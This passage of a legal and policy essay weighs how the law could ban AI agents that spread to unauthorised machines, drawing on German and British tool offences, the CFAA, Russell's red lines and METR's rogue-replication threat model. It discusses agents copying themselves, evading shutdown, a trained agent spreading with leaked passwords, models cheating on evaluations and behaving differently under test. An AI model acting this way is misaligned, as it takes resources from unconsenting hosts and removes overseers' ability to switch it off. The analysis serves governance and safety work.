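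Three people challenged the provision in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). One ran a firm that tested companies' security by breaking into their systems at their request. Another was a professor in Berlin who gave his students nmap and similar tools. The third was an ordinary Linux user who had nmap on his computer. In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court dismissed all three complaints because it found that the provision did not apply to what they did.

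The judges had to decide what a program's purpose is. They began with dictionaries, which define a purpose as what somebody wants to achieve by an act. They then looked at the Code's provision on counterfeiting, which refers to what equipment is suited for, and noted that commentators read even that narrowly enough to exclude a good colour photocopier. They concluded that a program doesn't have a criminal purpose just because it is suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. The developer must have written or modified the program intending that someone use it for these offences, and there must be outward signs of that intention. These could be the form of the program itself, or sales methods and advertising plainly aimed at illegal use. The judges left the details to the lower courts.

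The professor and the Linux user had described tools that were merely suitable for crime, so the offence did not cover them. The man from the security firm also collected real malware from hacker forums, and the judges accepted that its makers had probably written it for crime. He still lacked the mental element of the offence, because he meant to use the malware only on systems whose owners had hired him. On this element, the court followed the prevailing view among German scholars that a person need only see a future crime as possible and accept it, which is a lower bar than the direct intention the convention requires.

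The Chaos Computer Club and the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society of computer scientists, had told the court that the whole inquiry rested on a mistake, because programs have no definite purpose and any apparent purpose comes from the situation in which somebody uses them. Looking to the developer's intention answers part of this objection, since developers do have purposes, but it also makes it hard to convict a careful developer who leaves nothing incriminating in the code or the advertising. Four years after the decision, a proposed amendment to an inquiry report of the Bundestag (2013) still mentioned uncertainty among security firms and universities, and recommended a review of how the hacking offences affected the search for security holes.

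Britain's law depends on what a person intends or believes, not on what a tool was designed to do. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to "any article", including any program or data in electronic form, which would plainly cover a model's weights. A person who makes or adapts an article commits an offence if they intend it to be used in one of the Act's main offences. A person who supplies one need only believe that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Parliament added the section in 2006. At first, a person who obtained a tool was guilty only if they meant it to go to others, but a later amendment also covered obtaining one for one's own crimes.

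The Berlin professor's case shows how much the wording matters. He assumed that a small share of his students misused the tools he gave them, and he had heard of actual cases. This didn't count against him in Germany, because the tools' purpose wasn't criminal. Under section 3A, an English prosecutor would have to ask whether he supplied the tools believing that an offence was likely. He didn't think an offence was likely from any particular student, but he did think it likely that some of his students would commit one over the years. Section 3A doesn't make clear which of these beliefs counts. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is in the same position, but with a few million users.

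### Usefulness and advertising in American law

Two American statutes on other technologies depend less on intent. Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to intentionally make, possess or sell a device whose design "renders it primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, if the device or any part of it crosses state lines. The defendant must know or have reason to know this about the design, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the maker wanted anyone to eavesdrop.

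The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* takes examples from the legislative history. The statute covers transmitters in martini olives and microphones disguised as cuff links, staplers or cigarette packs, but not the dish-shaped microphones that broadcasters use at sports events. A dish may well pick up a distant conversation better than a device in an olive does, so coverage can't depend on how well the device eavesdrops. It presumably depends on what other uses the device has, and a microphone hidden in an olive has very few.

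According to the manual, a "device" also includes a set of parts from which somebody could readily assemble one, if the parts were designed or intended for that. A similar provision would be useful for agents, because their parts often come from different people. One person publishes a scaffold that needs a model to work, another publishes a model that does nothing until prompted, and a user combines them. If a rule covered only finished systems, both publishers could claim they had not made one. A rule that also covered parts would remove that defence for the scaffold's author if the scaffold had no other use, but probably not for the model's publisher.

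Section 2512 also makes it an offence to advertise even an ordinary device for secret interception, so somebody can break the law by advertising a tape recorder that they could lawfully sell.

Section 1201 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* is about tools for getting round the digital locks on copyrighted works. It forbids making, providing or trafficking in a technology, or any component of one, that meets one of these conditions:

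- its maker designed or produced it primarily to get round such a lock;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that;
- the defendant, or somebody acting with the defendant, markets it for that use.

Meeting one of the tests is enough, as the American law firm Vondran Legal notes, citing *RealNetworks v. Streambox*, a 2000 court decision. In a case against Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, the court explained that Congress was targeting people who traffic in these tools as well as those who break the locks, in an opinion Seltzer reproduced for a law course.

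The second condition would disadvantage free software. A harmless agent that a student writes to see whether it can move between two laptops has no commercially significant use. A rule about agents that borrowed this condition would be better without the word "commercially", so that the test was whether the system has any substantial lawful use.

### Possible tests and the evidence for them

These statutes suggest four tests that a "designed to" clause about agents could use: what the maker intended, what the system is mainly good for, what people are likely to do with it, and what it can do.

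A test of the **maker's purpose** needs evidence of what the maker intended, such as messages between colleagues, design documents and successive versions of the code. Agents may leave better evidence than ordinary malware, because their makers write many of the instructions in plain English. A prosecutor has to infer a worm author's purpose from code, such as a routine that scans for other machines, whereas an agent's identity file might contain an instruction to copy itself to every host it can reach. However, agents such as OpenClaw also write their own memory files, so a prosecutor would need the file's history to prove that a person wrote the incriminating line.

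An expert could determine a system's primary function by running it to see what it mostly does, or by removing the part that does the spreading to see whether anything useful remains. Removing that part is feasible with a scaffold, which consists of separate files. German commentators on the counterfeiting provision have suggested that a program should count only if it contains a distinct module usable only for forgery. No one could reliably identify a comparable module in a model.

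**Likely use** depends on the customers. A company that runs a hosted model has logs of what people ask it to do, and complaints from hosts would show what happened afterwards. A company that publishes weights has almost no such records and would have to infer how people use the system from forums and public incidents. Where the maker offered the system also matters, since a tool on a criminal marketplace is likely to have criminal buyers.

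**Bare capability** is the easiest to prove, because a laboratory can measure it with tests such as RepliBench. A success is conclusive for that combination of model, scaffold and environment, but a failure is weaker evidence because a better scaffold might later succeed. The Beijing scientists' red line is based on capability, but the German judges and the drafters of the Budapest Convention rejected that standard for ordinary software.

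Training records are relevant to several of the tests. A document that sets "persists after shutdown" as a goal is evidence of purpose, and the training's effect on the model is evidence of function or capability. German courts can treat marketing as the outward sign of an intention, while the copyright statute makes it a sufficient ground by itself. Moltbunker's advertising would count against it under either approach, even if its software doesn't work.

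### The tests applied to four systems

Suppose a legislature forbids making or supplying an agent "designed to spread to unauthorised infrastructure" and must choose a test for "designed to". The table shows the result for four systems under each test. The fleet manager is a program that starts more copies of a firm's agents when work piles up and stops them when the work is done, all inside the firm's own cloud account.

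| System | Maker's purpose | Primary function | Likely use | Bare capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold written to install itself on any reachable host | Covered | Covered | Covered once other people have it | Covered only with a model good enough to run it |
| General coding model that could spread if asked | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Fleet manager inside its own account | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it would work with someone else's login |
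| Agent whose training rewarded spreading, though nobody intended it | Not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear | Covered |

Most people voting for such a clause would have the self-installing scaffold in mind, and bare capability is the worst test for it. The scaffold can't do anything without a model, so a strict capability rule would let its author publish it as long as somebody else supplied the model. The other tests avoid this problem, although "any reachable host" may need some care. If the only reachable hosts are ten machines in a laboratory whose owner has agreed, the author hasn't designed the scaffold to go anywhere unauthorised, whatever it would do on another network.

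The positions reverse for the general coding model, which only the capability test clearly covers. The likely-use test gives the professor's answer again, no for each customer and yes for the whole customer base. The maker's position would change if it advertised the model as an agent that nobody can switch off. A user can also change the result by adding a prompt that tells the model to spread. Under the British and European wording, that user has arguably "adapted" the system. The user certainly has the purpose, and so becomes the person to prosecute.

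The fleet manager's purpose and main function are to make copies, and its customers buy it for that. If a legislature wrote "designed to replicate" without the word "unauthorised", the first three entries in the fleet manager's row would change to "covered", and a routine piece of cloud engineering would be illegal. Choosing a different test would not fix this, because the fault is in the description of the forbidden conduct. With "unauthorised" included, only the capability test still causes a problem, because a program that can start agents in one account can usually start them in another if somebody gives it the password.

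### When training produces the tendency

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The developer writes a scoring rule, the model attempts a task many times, and the training process makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

Suppose a company trains an agent to finish long computing jobs on a simulated network, with points for each job done on time. The simulated machines crash at random. An agent loses less work, and so scores better, if it has put a copy of itself on another machine. Some of the other simulated machines belong to different departments, and an old log file contains their passwords. After enough rounds, the agent puts copies wherever it can log in. The team wrote nothing about copies into the scoring rule, and nobody on the team wanted the agent to leave its own machines.

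The German test requires both an intention and an outward sign of it. A prosecutor could argue that the scoring rule is the closest thing a trained agent has to a blueprint, and that the developer wrote it deliberately. That is true, but the developer wanted the agent to finish jobs, so there is at most the outward sign here.

Courts are unlikely to stretch a criminal statute to treat an agent as "designed to" spread just because its training rewarded spreading. This reading uses "designed" as people do when they say that evolution designed the eye to see. It would also cover thousands of other habits that the agent keeps because they were rewarded, including many that no one has noticed. The Bundesverfassungsgericht treated even the smaller step from purpose to suitability as a breach of the constitutional rule that criminal offences must be certain.

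A test based on function works little better, because the agent is mainly useful for finishing jobs and spends only a little effort on making spare copies of itself. Without the word "primarily", the test would cover the agent, but it would also cover any tool with one harmful function.

A test based on likely use has a more technical problem. The basic British offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intends to get into a system and knows that they have no permission. A customer who starts a computing job has no such intention. If the agent then logs in to a stranger's server, nobody may have committed the offence, in which case the developer hasn't supplied an article for use in one. A new clause could avoid this problem by basing the test on what the system itself is likely to do, rather than what people are likely to do with it.

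Only the capability test covers this agent, and it treats the agent the same as the general coding model, which may be equally skilled. The coding model spreads if somebody tells it to, while the job-running agent spreads when somebody asks for something else. The agent's behaviour is much more worrying, but none of the four tests is designed to detect this difference.

A legislature could base a fifth test on tendency, meaning how often an agent spreads when nobody has asked it to. Testers would give the agent ordinary tasks, leave other machines within reach and count how often it spread to them. To find out whether training was responsible, they could run the same trials on a version saved before the training, or on one trained with a different scoring rule. The count would depend heavily on which tasks and networks they chose, though, and the agent might behave better if it recognised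 that it was being tested. Somebody would also have to decide whether spreading once in ten thousand tasks is too often. The saved versions and training logs usually belong to the developer, so a prosecutor would need a way to get them.

The case becomes easier once the developer knows that the agent spreads. Suppose a tester reports that spare copies are turning up in the wrong departments, and the company releases the agent anyway because it finishes more jobs than its rivals. The American and British tool offences depend mostly on knowledge, which the company now has. It still hasn't *designed* the agent to spread in the ordinary sense, unless continuing to train in favour of behaviour it knows about counts as adapting the agent. An offence of releasing an agent that one knows will spread without permission would cover the company either way, and wouldn't need the words "designed to".

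A company could avoid committing such an offence by never running the trials, because it would then never acquire the knowledge. Adding the bugging statute's phrase "having reason to know" would remove some of the advantage of not running them, but a court would then have to decide what a competent developer should have suspected from a scoring rule that never mentioned copies.

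## The case for a specific ban

Avoiding such trials helps a company only if a prosecutor has to prove what it knew. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would require developers to show a regulator, before releasing a system, that it will not copy itself. A developer that had run no trials would have no evidence to give the regulator.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, Russell points out that governments already require proof of safety for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. But "safe" is too vague for anyone to prove that an AI system meets it, so he suggests starting with a few "red lines", which are kinds of obviously unacceptable behaviour. Self-replication and breaking into other computers come first on his list, ahead of divulging classified information and defaming real people. A system that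 crossed a red line would have to be shut down at once and removed from the market, and its provider might be fined. Russell thinks that staying within the lines is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it.

### What a developer would have to prove

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Russell and eight co-authors, separates harmful uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviour by the system itself. A rule about behaviour applies even if a person asked for the behaviour. The best evidence of compliance would be a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program can't do something. Another option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The paper also calls for built-in safeguards in case the safety case is wrong. It stresses that including a line on its list doesn't amount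 to calling for it in regulations, so Russell's Senate statement is better evidence of support for a legal ban.

Developers of today's large language models probably couldn't meet this requirement, as some supporters admit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website in support of the Global Call, gives two reasons. Nobody understands how these models work well enough to guarantee what they will do, and models that learn by imitating people may pick up unsafe behaviour, including a tendency to preserve themselves. The post also says measured error rates are insufficient, because attackers deliberately search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

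Even extensive testing cannot rule out unauthorised copying. If an agent completes three million test tasks without making an unauthorised copy, testers can be about 95% confident that it does so less than once in a million tasks of that kind. An agent that copied itself once in a million tasks would still do so ten times a day, on average, if it handled ten million tasks daily. The tests would also be a poor guide to how the agent would respond to a prompt that an attacker had designed.

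The post answers that the required level of safety should depend on what people need for their protection, not on what developers can currently achieve. Developers who can't prove compliance would have to build a different kind of system. This position is consistent, but it means that a rule about one narrow kind of behaviour could keep every general-purpose agent off the market. Anyone who wants to ban unauthorised copying but keep using coding agents would have to accept weaker evidence than proof, or settle for punishing the copying after it happens.

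### A line that developers can recognise

One argument for banning self-replication specifically is that both the act of copying and its result are easy to identify. Developers are more likely to obey a rule if they can tell in advance what would break it. Under a general duty of care, a company has to guess what a court will later consider reasonable. If this is right, a specific ban should work better than relying on the general duty.

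The OECD post similarly compares a ban on copying with a ban on "power-seeking". An agent that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job is in a sense increasing its power, and a tester would struggle to say when this became excessive. With copying, a tester can check whether a second instance is running. For unclear cases, the post proposes that regulators describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then use examples to narrow the gap between them.

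BobClaw, whose identity files moved while its model stayed put, falls into that gap. The post also follows the Beijing statement in defining self-replication as an AI copying *or improving* itself without human approval. Improvement is much harder to recognise than copying, since an agent that adds a note to its memory file after a mistake has arguably improved itself. The argument from clarity works well for a rule against starting a working instance on a machine whose owner hasn't agreed, but less well for the wording the signatories chose.

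A clear line might also help governments to agree. Russell argues that every state has an interest in keeping AI systems under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The OECD post adds that without a common minimum standard, countries and companies competing for leadership in AI will put speed before safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the text from Beijing, cites the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped to avert nuclear war, and proposes its red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the statement. Their response is encouraging, but it committed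 them to nothing because the statement was not binding.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for lines that are "clear and verifiable", but a ban on copying would be easier to make clear than to verify. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. Ordinary training already spreads a model over many chips and saves many versions of it. CFCs were easier to inspect because they came from chemical plants. A government might also want to use a spreading agent as a weapon, and it would presumably call the spread authorised. States could more easily check whether other states require tests before release.

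### Few honest uses for unauthorised copies

Russell and his co-authors think that a good red line should forbid only what is obviously unacceptable, meaning severe harm that most societies already condemn. An agent copying itself onto other people's systems without permission seems to qualify. A firm that wants spare copies of an agent can run them on machines it owns or rents. An agent that installs itself anywhere else takes computing power, and perhaps data, from somebody who hasn't agreed. A ban limited to copying without permission would prevent this harm with little effect on honest users.

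This argument doesn't support the wording in the World Economic Forum article, which forbids AI systems from copying themselves autonomously and makes no exception for copying with permission. The coding agent that started a spare instance on machine ten would break that rule, even though its firm had let it use the machine. Russell's statement to reporters in Hong Kong fits the argument better. "We don't want AI systems to replicate themselves without permission," he said, according to China Daily (2025).

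Some unauthorised copying might be well meant. Somebody could release an agent that enters strangers' computers to repair a security hole before criminals find it. A supporter of the ban can reply that the repair may break something, so the owner should still decide whether to allow it.

### Copies and the off switch

An operator's usual last resort with a misbehaving agent is to switch it off. This doesn't stop a copy that can run without the original, and the operator can't switch off a copy on a machine they don't know about. An agent that copies itself can therefore take away this last resort before it has done any other harm. Supporters conclude that the law should forbid the copying itself, even if the copy has caused no damage.

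Russell asked for a compulsory kill switch in *AI Regulation* (2023), his opening statement at a Senate hearing that July. Operators would have to use it if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records a similar recommendation from the first IDAIS meeting, that October. If a red line were crossed, the system would have to be terminated immediately, "including all copies".

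An AI company can cut off copies that call its hosted model, but Air and colleagues see "no single off switch" for copies that have their own weights. For open models, Russell proposes that every copy register itself and contain code that would let a regulator terminate it. This would work for users who leave the code in place, but people who want an agent to spread would remove it. Russell also refers to a proposal for hardware controls that prevent unsafe systems from running, and those would be harder to remove.

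### Why the spread may be irreversible

If nobody can switch off every copy, the spread may be permanent. The argument for acting beforehand has these steps:

1. Once copies are running on enough machines under enough different owners, nobody may be able to find and remove all of them.
2. Any copy that remains can make more.
3. Fines and prison sentences come after the event and can't bring the copies back under control.
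4. The law should therefore stop such systems before any of them spreads.

The OECD post goes further than the third step and claims that penalties "cannot deter" behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control. This seems too strong, because the threat of prison can deter the people who would build or release an agent, even if it means nothing to the agent itself.

Barnett considers the release of autonomous AI models "almost impossible" to reverse. He cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, considered extreme countermeasures, including setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses. Barnett sees no clear point of no return that governments could recognise in time, so he advises them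 to act early.

He also concedes that some systems could spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm, so the argument also needs a premise about how dangerous the copies are. Agents that nobody could get rid of, but that only earned a little money from gig work, would be closer to the computer viruses eggsyntax had in mind.

Barnett mainly wants governments to track AI chips and prepare to limit training, so his main remedy isn't a ban on copying either. He thinks it is much easier not to train a dangerous model than to stop people running it afterwards. Someone convinced by the irreversibility argument might decide that a ban on copying comes too late.

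### METR's threat model, stage by stage

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has broken the danger down into the abilities an agent would need. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) calls the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation". The agent must make money, use it to obtain computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and change its approach when a strategy fails. METR later called the threat "rogue replication". In its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR describes this as an agent's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to evade their attempts to shut it down.

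An agent first needs the **weights**. METR's 2023 paper assumes that an agent could get them, but leaves out the ability to steal them from a developer, because METR wanted to know what a model could do if somebody had already leaked or stolen it.

METR had most doubt about whether agents could acquire **money and computing power**. An agent might do freelance work or commit cybercrime, but fraud-prevention teams and the police would be trying to detect it. METR expected that agents would need to be much more reliable, in much more complex operations, than they had been so far. It had seen agents complete difficult coding tasks that take a person an hour, but also make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

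**Growth in number** depends on the previous stage, since a copy that can't pay for its own machine can't get another unless it steals one. According to the 2023 paper, copies with money could increase their numbers, run faster, improve their scaffolds and possibly train more advanced successors. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes self-replication as essential to METR's model, because it turns one agent into many. Agents have completed the copying step in laboratory tests, including those of Air and colleagues.

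**Evading shutdown** requires the agent to notice that a host or an investigator is close to shutting it down, and to try something else. METR doubted this ability too, for much the same reasons, and judged rogue replication "very unlikely" within six months if progress stayed on trend.

That judgement relied on the agent's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too low for a catastrophic risk of this kind. METR couldn't rule out a sudden jump in ability, and it didn't assess whether the model was inclined to replicate.

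The six months are over, and the measurements have become much less certain. In June, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 71 hours after excluding attempts in which the model had cheated. The uncertainty range was 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The bottom of that range is about the worst case that METR had projected for April, so we can no longer assume that the horizon is safely below 20 hours. These estimates don't show that Sol could keep rented servers hidden from fraud investigators for months, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and agents have tended to do worse in messier settings.

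### How much timing matters

Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and that defenders remove copies at a rate *r* per day. If there are N(0) copies at the start, the expected number after *t* days is:

N(t) = N(0)e^((b−r)t)

Here *e* is about 2.718. The rates below are invented to show how the formula behaves, starting from one copy.

| b | r | Room for more copies | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
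|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Unlimited | 20 | 400 | 8,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 copies at most | 20 | 290 | 890 |

With *b* at 0.2, each copy makes another about every five days. If *r* is 0.1, the number of copies doubles in about seven days. If *r* is 0.3, defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear, and the spread dies out. If the expected number of copies after 30 days is 0.05, the chance that any remain is at most one in twenty.

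These are averages, and luck matters a lot at the beginning. If copies multiply and disappear independently at the rates in the first row, a single copy has a 50% chance of eventually leaving no descendants. In the other half of cases, there are about 16,000 copies on average after 90 days. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all die out falls to about one in a thousand.

If defenders raise *r* from 0.1 to 0.3 on day 30, the expected number of copies takes another 30 days to fall back to one. If they wait until day 90, it takes another 90 days, and at first they have to remove about 2,400 copies a day instead of six. A real response team may also have a fixed capacity. If a team takes over all the removals and can remove 100 copies a day, it falls behind once there are more than 500 copies, because 500 copies make 100 new ones daily. One copy grows to 500 in about 62 days.

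The calculation supports quick removal more directly than it supports a ban. A ban could help by deterring people from releasing the first copy. It could also raise *r* if it let hosts remove an unauthorised agent without first establishing that it had done damage. Otherwise, hosts might spend a week taking legal advice, and at the rates in the first row the number of copies would double in that time.

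### The limits of hardware and money

Critics can reply that exponential growth would end early, because copies need somewhere to run. The table's last row uses a standard formula in which growth slows as the available places fill up. This makes almost no difference in the first month, but by day 90 there are about 890 copies instead of 8,100.

Money may limit the number of copies more than hardware does. If each copy rented a machine for $40 a day, 8,100 copies would have to earn $324,000 a day. They would be competing for the same gig work, or trying the same scams on people who had started to recognise them. Barnett notes that the vast majority of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, whose owners have a strong incentive to notice customers who don't pay.

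But he also points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on just a few, and that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. An agent pays no rent on stolen machines, and a copy that calls a hosted model needs only a cheap server and a working key. Limiting the number of copies doesn't make the spread reversible either, because a thousand copies that nobody can find are as permanent as a million. It does limit their computing power, and so the harm they could do.

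## The case that existing law is enough

In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Prosecutors convicted him under a general statute against entering computers without permission, and did not need a law about copying. Opponents of a new offence for AI agents can argue that this statute, which is now much broader, already forbids the harmful part of unauthorised spread, whether or not the intruder makes copies.

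### The worm and its author

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Morris's conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). According to the judgment, Morris wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. His worm exploited bugs in Sendmail, a program for transferring email, and "finger", a program that gives out limited information about a computer's users. It also used a feature that let someone with privileges on one machine have the same privileges on another without a password, and it could guess passwords.

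Morris meant the worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it. Several copies would slow a machine down, so the worm first checked whether each computer already had one. A programmer could have kept the worm out by making a computer always report that it did. To get round this, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A machine that reported a copy 700 times would have taken on a hundred extra copies. Shutting a machine down killed the worm on it, but people typically did that only every week or two.

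Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby prevented their authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The judges disagreed, mainly because Congress had changed the wording. A 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version put "intentionally" only before the access. To prove intent, the government therefore only had to show that Morris meant his program to enter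 other people's computers.

He also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all of which were on the network. The court replied that he had not used the mail and finger programs in any way related to their intended function. There was also evidence that he had designed the worm to break into computers where he had no account by guessing passwords. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

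Someone who releases an agent today so that it will spread would be in much the same position as Morris. The government did not have to prove that he had picked each machine, so it shouldn't matter that an agent picks its own targets or finds a way in that its author never thought of. The law had no "designed to" clause, but the worm's design still helped to convict Morris because it was evidence of the access he intended.

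### The offences in the current Act

Congress has since amended the Act, usually called the CFAA, several times. Cotter (2026) explains in *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* that it now covers nearly any device connected to the internet. Four of its offences could apply to a spreading agent.

| Subsection | What the person does | What must result | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
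| (a)(2)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access | The person obtains information | Intends the access |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causes the transmission of a program, code or command | Damage | Knows of the transmission and intends the damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorisation | Damage and loss | Intends the access |

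The Act does not define access, but logging in to a server with a stolen key clearly counts. The offence is the same whether the agent then installs a copy, starts a helper or only reads a file, so a prosecutor would not have to decide whether an agent like BobClaw, whose model stays with an AI company, has copied *itself*.

The transmission offence can apply even if nobody logs in, for example if an email makes the recipient's computer install an agent. But the sender has to intend the damage, so Morris would probably not have been guilty of it. A prosecutor today could charge the same conduct under the offence in the fourth row, which is the closest to the provision he was convicted under.

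Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An agent that uses so much of a processor that it slows the owner's work has impaired availability. Damage is harder to prove if the agent runs only at night on unused capacity. However, the offence in the first row requires only obtaining information, not causing damage. The Senate committee that considered the 1986 amendments treated merely observing data as obtaining it, and an agent could hardly install itself on a machine without reading something about the machine, such as how much memory it has.

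Three of the four offences require the person to intend the access. Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review* that most laws of this kind require the person to know about both the access and the lack of authorisation. That knowledge is easy to prove against someone who releases an agent to spread through a stranger's network.

The US government is already relying on the Act for cases involving AI. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Alston & Bird, the order did not widen the Act.

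### When a gate is closed

The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeds authorised access" in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. His purpose was improper, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person exceeds it only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* calls this the "gates-up-or-down" analysis.

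In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard a case about a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. The court held that collecting data anyone can see is not access without authorisation.

Under these decisions, the Act still covers most unauthorised spread, including by an agent that gets through a closed gate by guessing or stealing a password. BobClaw's gate was open, because it used its owner's login, with her consent, at a company that rents servers to the public. This would be less certain if the company's terms banned unattended software, because the Supreme Court did not decide whether contract terms can count as a gate or only technical barriers can. Cotter points out that courts also differ over websites that require a login.

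The coding agent that left its own access key on a customer's server is a harder case. The customer had let it in to install a program, so leaving the key might have breached only the customer's instructions. If it came back with the key a month later, a charge of unauthorised access would be much stronger, because the customer had allowed only one login.

### Permission from the user but not from the website

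*Amazon v. Perplexity* tests what happens when a user permits an agent but the system's owner refuses it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that the assistant did neither, and sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502, California's computer-crime statute.

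Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order until trial) in March 2026. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". Under this approach, permission from the agent's user cannot replace permission from the system's owner.

The Ninth Circuit soon put her order on hold, and on 4 August set it aside. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, contacts Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges took this to mean a person. They called the assistant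 "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the person who accessed Amazon. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the user's permission was enough.

The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals, and they relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They reached the same result under section 502, although McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, considers that statute broader.

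The judges limited their ruling to the assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before them, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had argued that users, not Perplexity, access the website, and it welcomed the decision. A software trade association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

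Amazon then changed its complaint, and the new version accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the August ruling, since an employee who tries out the assistant on Amazon is plainly a person. In the latest decision, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case has not reached trial.

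Few spreading agents would benefit from the August ruling. A copy on a rented server contacts other machines directly rather than through a user's browser, and Ropes & Gray think such a design might lead to a different result. The ruling could still protect the developer of an agent that runs on customers' computers. If the agent logged in to a stranger's server from a customer's laptop, the same reasoning would treat the customer as the person who accessed the server, even though the customer might not have known about it.

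### The British Act

Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so the section is well suited to programs that choose their own targets. Someone who releases an agent to guess passwords commits the offence even if every guess fails.

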